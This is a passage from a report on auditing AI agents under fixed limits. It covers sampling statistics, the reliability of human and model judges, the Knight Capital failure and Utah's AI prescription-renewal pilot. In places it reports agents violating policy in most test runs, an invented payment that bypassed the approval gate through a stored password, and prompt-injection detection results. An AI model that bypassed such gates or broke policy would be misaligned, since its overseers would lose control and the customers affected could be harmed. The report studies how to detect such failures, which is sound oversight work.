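Let p be the true share of improper payments. If she reviews n independent random payments, the chance that none is improper is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

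For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np is about ln 20, or roughly 3. The upper bound is therefore about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a sample of that size would contain at least one improper payment at least 95% of the time.

| Cases reviewed, none improper | 95% upper bound | Improper payments a day at that rate, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
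| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A sample of 250 payments with no violations is still compatible with 120 improper payments a day. Each violation the auditor finds raises the upper bound on the violation rate. With one improper payment in a sample of n, the bound is about 4.7/n, so she would need about 4,700 cases to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

The formula holds only if the reviewer recognises every improper payment in the sample. If she catches only a share s of them, the bound is about 3/(s × n). A reviewer who catches 80% needs 3,750 clean cases to support the same claim that a perfect reviewer could support with 3,000.

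The auditor should draw the sample from the reconciled ledger after the payments have gone out, so that nobody can predict which ones she will check. Ten payments from one conversation may all repeat one mistake, so they provide much less evidence than ten independent cases. She can examine certain groups more closely, such as payments above 4,000 dollars, but she must then calculate a rate for each group or weight the results. From each simulated business, Yu and colleagues took 30 calls that their rules had flagged and 50 that the rules had cleared. This was a good way to study the rules' errors, but the raw share of violations in such a sample would be much higher than the true share.

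The count restarts when the model or prompt changes, because the bound applies only to the system that produced the sample. Hua and colleagues ran two models on the same customer-service tasks under the same policies. One broke the policy in 123 of 164 runs and the other in 151 of 163. If the bank replaces its model after 2,900 clean cases, those cases are not reliable evidence about the new one. Changing a sentence in the prompt could also alter when the agent asks for confirmation.

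Evidence about the gate can remain valid after the model changes, as long as the gate stays the same. Auditing Standard 2201 already lets American auditors of public companies rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if the program hasn't changed and the company's controls over changes are effective. They can't reuse earlier tests of the agent's own judgement this way. Checking 3,000 cases at five minutes each takes 250 hours, so a bank that rewrites its prompt every week will probably never finish a count before the prompt changes again. It can change the prompt less often or accept a weaker bound.

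### How reliable human reviewers are

Research in medicine supports the OCC's warning that people who approve actions in high volume may not work as a check. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Automation bias is this tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of one's own judgement. The message "gate: allowed" on a payment screen is also a suggestion, although a payment is much easier to check than a scan.

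Frequent warnings cause the opposite problem. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right, but people who dismiss warnings all day can easily dismiss one that matters.

When reviewers have too many cases, they can end up signing off without reading them. In 2023, ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that doctors at the health insurer had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the article's account of its process. If the figures are right, an audit that checked only for a doctor's name on each denial would have found nothing wrong. Finance had a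 similar scandal after the 2008 crisis, when an employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month.

An auditor can use the log to check how long reviewers spend on each case and what share they refuse, but mixing known bad cases into the queue is a better test of how well they work. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, then s is roughly 0.8 in the formula above. Reviewers should also reach a verdict before they see the gate's decision or the agent's explanation, to avoid the effect that Dratsch and colleagues found.

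### How reliable language-model judges are

A language model could read all 300,000 traces, but the quality of its verdicts depends heavily on the question. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate software through its screens, three model judges decided whether the agent had completed its task and found the right evidence. They matched human labels on 88% to 92% of 126 runs. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with human annotators on 200 cases from coding agents. The judges did well on narrow checks, such as those on file reading, but struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking everything it did over a long log.

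Policy compliance often requires the same long view, and the worst result so far comes from the judge that Mishra and colleagues used on their flight-booking agent. Its verdicts compare with those of the human annotators as follows:

| | Humans found a violation | Humans found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found a violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge found none | 4 | 44 |

The 39.6% agreement mentioned earlier corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.084, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge flagged 38 of the 42 real violations, but only 24% of its flags were correct, and none of its flags for the confirmation rule were. Repeating the question wouldn't have exposed the problem, because in a separate test the judge gave the same answer more than 90% of the time.

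Percentage agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. A judge that never reported a violation would have agreed with the humans in 165 of these 207 cases, or 80%, while missing every violation. Hua and colleagues took a majority vote of three models, which matched human verdicts on 27 of 30 customer-service runs and 24 of 30 office runs. The models flagged violations in only 8 of all 60 office runs, so the office result is weak evidence that they can find one. An auditor should ask how many real violations a judge caught and how many of its alarms were false.

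A bank could use a judge to choose traces for people to read in addition to the random sample. The bank should first test the judge on its own traces, with labels from its compliance staff. Mishra and colleagues' judge would have saved little work even in this role. It cleared only 48 of the 207 cases, and 4 of those were violations.

### From exceptions to a report

An exception is anything that reconciliation, the rules or a reviewer has flagged. For the payment to account 9046, the auditor would look up which login made it, find that the login belongs to the machine that runs the agent's programs, and then find the program and stored password that let the payment bypass the gate. She would then search the ledger for every other payment made with that login, since one cause can produce many exceptions. Other exceptions will come from a rule that doesn't match the policy, a fault in the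 gate, or a payment that should not have been made even though every rule allowed it.

The check itself may also be wrong. Hua and colleagues examined 22 false alarms and traced 15 to information that existed only as ordinary text. In one, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address in the message, but the rule checked only a separate list of recipients. The other 7 arose from different readings of the policy.

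Kekatos and colleagues found a fault of this kind in their own script, which treated any tool with "ack" (for "acknowledge") in its name as an approval. It therefore counted unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack as approvals. After they corrected this and a similar error, detection of AgentDojo attacks rose from 61.6% to 70.1% and false alarms fell from 31.7% to 29.3%. They published both sets of figures. An auditor who changes a check after seeing the results should do the same, because otherwise she could adjust it until the exceptions disappeared.

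The auditor's report for April might then contain these findings, with invented figures:

- **Scope:** one model version, prompt version 14 and payment rules version 9, from 1 to 30 April.
- **Completeness:** 299,997 of 300,000 ledger payments matched a gate decision. Two of the others were duplicates after a delay, and one went around the gate.
- **Rules:** separately written rules flagged 41 traces, of which 30 were false alarms, 9 had a missing receipt and 2 remain unexplained.
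- **Sample:** reviewers found nothing improper in 1,000 random payments, and caught 18 of 20 planted cases. The 95% upper bound, adjusted for what they miss, is about 0.33%, or 33 payments a day.

Eighteen out of 20 is itself a rough estimate, so the report should give both numbers and not only the adjusted bound.

### Who should do the checking

The people who built the gate shouldn't extract the ledger data, write the second set of rules or choose the sample. Much of the published research lacks this separation. The two annotators in Mishra and colleagues' study were among its authors, and Kang and colleagues judged their own system against a list of steps that two of them had written.

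Internal auditors are employees, but they normally report to a committee of the board rather than to the managers who run the agent. They can have the widest access, including the live configuration, the rule files and complete conversations. They can also plant test payments and repeat their checks every month. However, their jobs depend on the organization they audit, and some will need outside help to read the gate's code.

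An outside assurance firm is more independent, although the company it examines usually pays it. The firm needs read-only access to the ledger and traces, a dated list of changes to the model, prompt, tools and rules, and a copy of the gate so it can rerun decisions. To handle the clinic's patient records, it would generally also need a contract under HIPAA. Suppliers often offer customers a SOC 2 report, which is an accounting firm's examination of the supplier's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period of months. Neither shows that a bank's rules match its policy, and if the supplier changed its model during the Type 2 period, the tests cover two different agents.

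Regulators can demand records that a firm would prefer not to show, and American bank regulators can also examine companies that provide certain services to banks. But examiners visit only occasionally and cover many banks. They need to be able to repeat part of the audit, so the bank should keep the old rule versions, the auditor's queries and the list of sampled cases. An examiner can then draw a few dozen payments from the ledger herself and check whether she reaches the same verdicts.

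Customers have the least access to the audit trail. As Hua and colleagues point out, a customer with a claim may have to get the evidence from the company the claim is against. In their design, the logging software sends the user a signed hash after every record. If the provider can't produce a matching trace within three days of a claim, the verifier rules in the user's favour. The design works only if the verifier is honest and the provider has installed the logging software correctly. But an auditor can treat missing evidence the same way, by counting any sampled payment without a trace as improper until the bank shows otherwise. If 3 of 1,000 sampled payments had no trace, the upper bound on the rate of improper payments would rise from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

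## Two deployments under fixed limits: automated trading and Utah prescription renewals

Unlike the invented bank and clinic, two real deployments under fixed limits have public records detailed enough to examine. American brokers have had to put automatic limits on their trading since 2011, and a regulator's investigation shows how one firm's limits failed. In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system handles prescription renewals, under an agreement the state has published.

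### The Market Access Rule

A broker with market access can send orders directly to a stock exchange, and its programs send them faster than anyone could check them by hand. In November 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which requires checks before an order leaves the firm. The rule covers trades that customers direct themselves, trades the broker makes for them and trades with the broker's own money, so it would also cover orders that a language model chose.

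The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the first case under the rule, sets out the main requirements:

- The controls must block orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a credit or capital limit set in advance.
- They must block orders outside set limits on price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.
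- The broker must keep a written description of the controls.
- At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

According to guidance from the SEC's staff, the broker must also block orders in securities that it or the customer may not trade, and allow only authorised people to use its trading systems. The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The broker therefore can't rely on a large customer's promise to check its own orders. A broker that buys the controls from a supplier still has this duty. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspection findings, criticises brokers who relied on suppliers' tools without understanding how they worked.

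The controls have to be "reasonably designed" to do all this, so a single bad order doesn't prove that a broker broke the rule, and an inspector has to look at how the controls were designed.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router, SMARS, took each customer's order (the "parent") and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. To fill an order for 1,000 shares, it might send ten child orders for 100 shares each.

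The SEC traced the failure back nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter had told Power Peg to stop once the parent order was full.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.
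4. On 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server. It started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parents that were already full.

In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executed trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. (The SEC (2013) press release gives more than 4 million as the number of *orders*, but the formal order refers to "millions" of orders and 4 million executions.) Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

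Knight had a warning almost an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Other customer orders, meant for pre-market trading, had triggered these emails. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and the staff who received them generally didn't read them.

After the open, senior staff noticed large positions building up. Their monitoring program showed trades only after they had happened. It didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when volume was high. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to fix the problem while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and those servers then started Power Peg too.

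### Which of the four claims failed

The main failure was in complete mediation. Knight had checks in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled orders internally, all before the router. The 212 customer orders were legitimate, so these checks correctly let them through. The router then created millions of child orders, with no adequate check between them and the market. In the bank example, the equivalent would be a gate that checked the customer's request to pay the printer but not the payments the agent then made.

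The router did have one limit of its own, a cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price. The cap didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, including these 212. It also didn't limit quantity, which was where Power Peg's fault lay.

The SEC's example of a suitable control was one that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. For a parent order of Q shares, let E be the shares already bought or sold and O the shares in child orders still waiting at an exchange. Before the router sends another child order for c shares, a gate at its exit would require

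E + O + c ≤ Q

For a customer who had ordered 1,000 shares and received them all, any new order would push the left side above 1,000, so the gate would reject it. The gate would have to keep its own count because the router's count had failed. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders had been filled, but nothing passed this information to the router.

The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a written position limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any software that could stop orders. Knight also lacked the automatic firm-wide capital limit that the Market Access Rule requires. Some of the orders were unlawful in themselves because Knight sold shares short without labelling the sales correctly or arranging to borrow the shares.

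The SEC didn't report that the earlier checks had misapplied their own rules, which was the only possibility Knight's compliance staff had looked into. When the rule took effect, the staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but they didn't ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Their written description of the controls omitted an important trading desk for almost a year. In October 2011, another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and the firm fixed that system without reviewing its controls as a whole.

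In March 2012, Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certification, which stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. He hadn't noticed this drafting mistake. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

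### What carries over to language models

SMARS was a conventional program that behaved the same way every time it ran the same code with the same flag, and an engineer could trace the fault to particular lines. No outsider was trying to manipulate it, and its inputs didn't include text that an attacker could have written.

Much of the lesson, though, is about the software around the decision, so it applies whatever makes the decision. The check belongs at the last point before an action takes effect, and it should limit the total as well as each action. Power Peg resembles an old tool that a bank has stopped using but left in its agent's tool list. A bank could also update the gate's rules on seven machines and miss one, as Knight did with its eighth server, so an auditor should read the rule version from every live machine. A bank should also rehearse switching its agent off, because undoing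 the latest change may make things worse, as it did at Knight.

Checks on prescription renewals are less certain than checks on trades. Comparing two numbers shows whether a customer has received more shares than she ordered, but no similar calculation can determine whether a patient's dizziness is a reason to stop a blood-pressure drug. Copying the right code to the eighth server would have prevented the trading fault, whereas a better prompt may only make an agent's mistake less frequent. If a broker let a language model choose trades, the Market Access Rule's limits could cap the losses without showing that any trade was right for the customer.

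### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Doctronic runs an online health service built on a large language model, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). A 2024 Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend certain rules so that a company can try an AI product. The terms of Doctronic's trial are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title, for a term of twelve months. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the trial on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

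A renewal goes through these steps:

1. An outside company verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs an old label or pill bottle. Software reads the drug and dose and compares the name with the verified identity.
3. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records. If it finds a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.
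4. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. The AI recommends a renewal or refers the case to a physician.

Some of the agreement's limits are easy for software to check and others aren't:

| Limit | What the check depends on |
|---|---|
| Only drugs on an agreed list | The drug's name |
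| No controlled substances, such as opioids | The drug's name |
| A supply for 30, 60 or 90 days | A number |
| No new drugs and no changes to treatment | The earlier prescription |
| A limited number of renewals before the patient sees a clinician | A count, although the agreement gives no maximum |
| Referral to a physician if the case is complex, the information conflicts or the drug may be causing harm | Mostly the AI's reading of the patient's answers |

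A gate could enforce the first five limits. The agreement doesn't specify whether software outside the model enforces them, though the state later reported "hard stops" against controlled substances. The last limit is the one meant to catch a patient whose condition has changed, but it relies on the model it is meant to restrain. The agreement mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for these referrals but doesn't specify them. As a backstop, patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system.

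Physicians' involvement shrinks over three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Review by a physician |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

In phase 3, at least nine out of ten harmful renewals would reach the pharmacy without a physician ever reviewing them, unless the AI, the patient or the pharmacist raised a concern. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before phase 3, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for moving from one phase to the next.

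Doctronic must log every decision point and send the state a monthly report with the number of renewals accepted and denied, rates of agreement, complaints and a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm it learns of. These are better records than HIPAA alone would require. But the agreement doesn't require anyone to compare Doctronic's log with what pharmacies received, the check that would reveal a renewal that bypassed the limits.

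Two of the state's concessions also weaken the evidence. The AI system doesn't have to provide patients with the medical records that Utah's telehealth law would otherwise require. The state also won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. Once phase 1 ends, an auditor couldn't treat a clinician's name on a prescription as proof that the clinician had seen the case.

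### The length of the list and the first 250

The list attached to the agreement has 192 numbered entries, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), first published by JAMA Health Forum, gives the same figure. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, from August 2026, gives 191, which is consistent with slides for the medical licensing board in which the State of Utah reported removing one drug. In November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had dropped two, which would leave 190. So the original number is 192, and the lower ones probably reflect later removals or rounding.

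The Utah list includes all three drugs from the invented clinic's list (lisinopril, metformin and atorvastatin), as well as vitamins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. Each entry gives a generic name, one or two diagnoses and a class, but no dose. Only rare entries, such as the lidocaine patch, specify a form. Hydrocortisone, for example, comes as a cream, a tablet and an injection, so software that compared only the name couldn't enforce the ban on injections that the state says applies.

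The other, more important disagreement is about how many renewals phase 1 covers. A state spokesperson said that it covered "the first 250 prescriptions of each medication class", in a MedPage Today article reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). The signed agreement refers twice to the first 250 *patients* and doesn't mention classes. That wording governs unless the office has changed it in writing, which it is allowed to do. The list has nine classes, so the spokesperson's version would require up to 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. Under the agreement's version, 250 patients are spread over 192 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug, so phase 1 could end before a physician had reviewed any renewals of some of the riskier drugs.

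### Five months of results

In May 2026 the state published data from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest overly cautious. When the first physician wanted more information before renewing, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician agreed with 97% of the recommended renewals.

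These percentages have different denominators, so it helps to convert them to 1,000 requests:

| Outcome | Out of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first physician agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| AI recommends renewal, neither physician agrees | 22 |
| AI refers the case, physician agrees | 193 |
| AI refers the case, physician finds this overly cautious | 87 |

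Fierce Healthcare calls the sample of requests small but gives no count, and no other source has published one. The pilot was still in phase 1 that August, which might mean that Doctronic hadn't yet reached 250 patients, or that the state had extended the reviews. The precision of the 91% figure depends heavily on the sample size. If there were 200 cases, including about 144 recommended renewals, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 85% to 95%. With 50 cases, it would run from about 78% to 97%. Even 250 cases with no errors would be consistent with a true error rate of 1.2%.

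The 97% also calls for caution because only the disputed cases went to a second physician, whose opinion could raise the AI's score but never lower it. A second physician might have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first one approved. A fairer test would give two physicians the same random cases, without showing either of them the AI's recommendation or the other's verdict. The slides for the board reported that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, but the reliability of this comparison depends on how the state chose the cases.

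An earlier and much higher figure probably describes urgent care rather than prescription renewals. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports the state's statement that Doctronic's recommendations matched physicians' in more than 99% of cases, and critics' reply that nobody had peer-reviewed this. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%.

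### What the results leave untested

The five-month data show how Doctronic's own physicians rated the AI's clinical judgement. They judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention it, they might approve the renewal too. Radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment often followed a machine's wrong suggestion, and a physician who sees "renewal recommended" may do the same.

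The data don't show that the limits would hold without supervision. In phase 1 a physician reviews renewals before they reach the pharmacy and should stop one at the wrong dose, whether or not any software would have caught it. To test the limits, the state would need to know how often the AI proposed a drug that wasn't on the list, a different dose or a renewal beyond the permitted number, and what stopped each proposal. The published percentages don't separate such cases from ordinary clinical disagreements.

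In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* disclosed that an outside red team had tried to misuse the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to "typical users" unlikely. That may be right, but it doesn't show whether a patient could get a drug by lying. The update reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The office acknowledged that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

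Missing medical records are a further weakness. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, examines the problem at length. It explains that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but doesn't reliably include test results, new diagnoses or a physician's notes. One of its examples is the blood test for kidney function that matters for metformin, so the invented clinic's metformin problem could also arise in Utah's system.

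The office considered requiring either access to a patient's full record or a free video appointment. It decided instead that Doctronic should recommend these options and record the reason if a patient declines the first or both. It argued that human prescribers also often renew without full records, and that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills from a dispensing record alone. It also cited an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement might exclude people who most need the service. But the office concedes in its memorandum that missing information does the most harm in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

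It also relies on the claim that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with its own proposals for drugs on the list. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the office wanted questions about bleeding before each renewal, with any "yes" going to a physician. It also wanted a physician visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results on file for these drugs. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, it wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It proposed banning automatic renewal of short courses of steroids and removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list.

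These proposals would turn several clinical concerns into rules that a gate can check. Software can block an apixaban renewal if no recent test result is on file, but it still has to rely on the patient to report bleeding.

### The medical objections and the state's replies

The state's medical licensing board learned of the agreement more than two months after the parties signed it, when patients could already use the system. On 20 April 2026, eleven of its fourteen members asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also wanted people with medical training to review such pilots before they start.

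The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, a physician was approving every renewal, and the board's role was advisory. They added that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

The physician's approval answers the board's objection well for phase 1, but the objection applies mainly to later phases. Officials said phase 2 would begin only once phase 1 had shown consistent safety. The agreement sets no pass mark, so nobody outside the office can check whether a 91% agreement rate is enough.

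The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, and its Utah chapter wrote to the board on 25 June. In their opening request, they urged the board to press for strong safeguards, continued physician oversight and consistency with established standards of practice, but didn't repeat the call for suspension. Federal law is a separate problem because Utah can waive only its own rules. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

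The criticism changed the pilot. The state's slides for the board list the removed drug, stronger requirements on health records, a clearer process for certain drugs and new liability terms. Doctronic's terms of service had denied any liability for malpractice and capped claims at 200 dollars or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office had proposed that neither the disclaimer nor the cap should apply to renewals. It also set up a joint working group with the board and commissioned an independent review to validate the data Doctronic reports.

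### The position by December 2026

Physicians were still approving every Doctronic renewal in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The agreement's first twelve months ended that month, and it allows one extension of up to a year. The public record doesn't show whether the state granted it. HealthDay reported in November that the state had kept the programme, but included no findings from the independent review.

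Doctronic's plans for phase 2 are also unclear. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check a 10% sample of cases then, whereas the agreement requires a physician to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. Unless the office has approved a change in writing, a 10% sample would break the agreement. A Doctronic founder also said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, in response to the referrals that physicians had found overly cautious. That might reduce the 87 unnecessary referrals in every 1,000 requests, but it could also increase the 22 renewals that neither physician supported, and the earlier results would no longer describe the system in use.

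On 5 October, Utah announced three more health pilots and agreements that will let two large health systems test AI tools. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that outside evaluators will help oversee the expanded programme. One pilot, from August AI, covers the same kind of renewal as Doctronic's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the system compares each request with Surescripts, checks for interactions and gaps in treatment, and screens patients for suicidal thoughts. August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight.

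Another company, Nolla Health, may go beyond renewals and start patients on any of eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, in weekly batches. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. By contrast, Doctronic's own physicians supplied the ratings in its five-month data.

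## How deployed behaviour departs from written policy

Knight's failure and Utah's trial left detailed public records. Most firms that run agents publish nothing comparable, so evidence of what happens after launch comes mainly from surveys, regulators' observations and press reports. These sources seldom show a particular agent breaking a particular rule, but they suggest several ways an agent can drift from its policy without anyone editing the policy. Each leaves signs that an assessor can look for.

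### How many firms run agents

The best British figures come from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms took part, but most detailed findings come from the 105 that answered in full. Of those, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2%, about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. The invented bank's invoice agent would therefore be unusual in Britain.

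Other surveys asked different people different questions. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software, surveyed banks with the research firm FT Longitude, as IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed large institutions in July and August 2026, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* (2026). CIO Dive (2026) gives figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, and Cognetryx, a software supplier, names the security company Anjuna as the sponsor of that survey. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) questioned executives in Britain. All the figures below are self-reported:

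| Survey | Who answered | Share using agents | What they said about limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | 105 UK financial firms | 80% | 2% give agents broad autonomy |
| SAS, Microsoft and FT Longitude, 2026 | 300 banking leaders in 31 countries | 41% | 42% lack a defined "kill switch" for AI models |
| Hong Kong securities regulator, 2026 | 20 large institutions and 78 local affiliates | 30%, and 25% in pilots | 90% connect AI tools to internal systems |
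| Cloud Security Alliance, 2026 | 340 responses | 62% | 93% of firms with agents give them autonomy |
| EY, 2025 | 50 UK executives | 48% | 26% have no or limited controls on whether AI complies with the law |

The 2% and 93% figures can't both describe the same kind of autonomy. An agent that moves customers' money without asking is autonomous in a much stronger sense than one that files a clerk's emails. The word "using" is just as imprecise. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* describes a global survey that found agents in the mainstream, but *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, puts the share of firms beyond the pilot stage at about 21%.

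In TechRadar's *Financial Services' next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain*, an executive at the automation company UiPath wrote that 48% of UK financial executives say their firms use agentic AI, yet more than a quarter report no or limited controls to ensure legal compliance. The article gives no source or date for these figures, but both match EY's September 2025 press release about a survey of 50 executives conducted between March and June that year. The 48% is therefore 24 people, and even if EY had chosen its sample at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 61%. The second figure is 26%, or 13 people, and the question covered AI systems in general. The release doesn't report how many of the 13 worked at firms with agents, so it doesn't support the claim that a quarter of British firms with agents lack controls on them.

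None of these figures measures how many firms have a gate that can refuse a tool call, or how many log the refusals. The nearest evidence on logging comes from a 2025 survey of British finance staff by Smarsh, which sells software for archiving communications. RegTech Analyst's *Smarsh survey reveals AI trust issues in UK finance* reports that 38% were unsure whether their company monitored or captured its AI's output, and 21% said it didn't. At most 41% could therefore say that it did, although some employees may not know about a log that exists. All of these surveys cover finance, so they don't measure how many clinics or health insurers run agents or record what the agents do.

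### Agents missing from the inventory

A firm can apply its policy only to the agents it knows about. Suppose a bank's payments team connects an agent to the ledger for a two-week trial. The team comes to rely on the agent, but nobody adds it to the bank's list of agents. Auditors who test the listed agents every quarter will then miss it.

In the SAS and Microsoft survey, 92% of respondents said that at least one large language model in their institution had emerged or was running outside formal governance. Both companies sell governance software, which gives them an interest in a high figure. The figure also covers models of every kind, so a chatbot that summarises meetings counts the same as an agent that can make payments. A survey by the security company TrendAI asked about agents more directly. IFA Magazine's *Financial services risk being overwhelmed by agentic AI wave* reports that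 about a third of financial firms said they lacked oversight of their agents, though TrendAI also sells products to address this problem.

Firms may leave an agent off the list because they didn't build it. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the FCA's October paper on good practice, *AI in financial services* (2026), covers third-party tools and tools embedded in other systems as well as those a firm develops itself.

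To find agents missing from the inventory, an assessor should start with other records. She can try to match each login on the payment system's list, which she already has from checking for second credentials, and each invoice from a model supplier to a registered agent. An agent that uses an employee's login is harder to find, but its activity may reveal it, as when a nurse's account renews a prescription every four seconds until three in the morning.

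### Permissions that grow after approval

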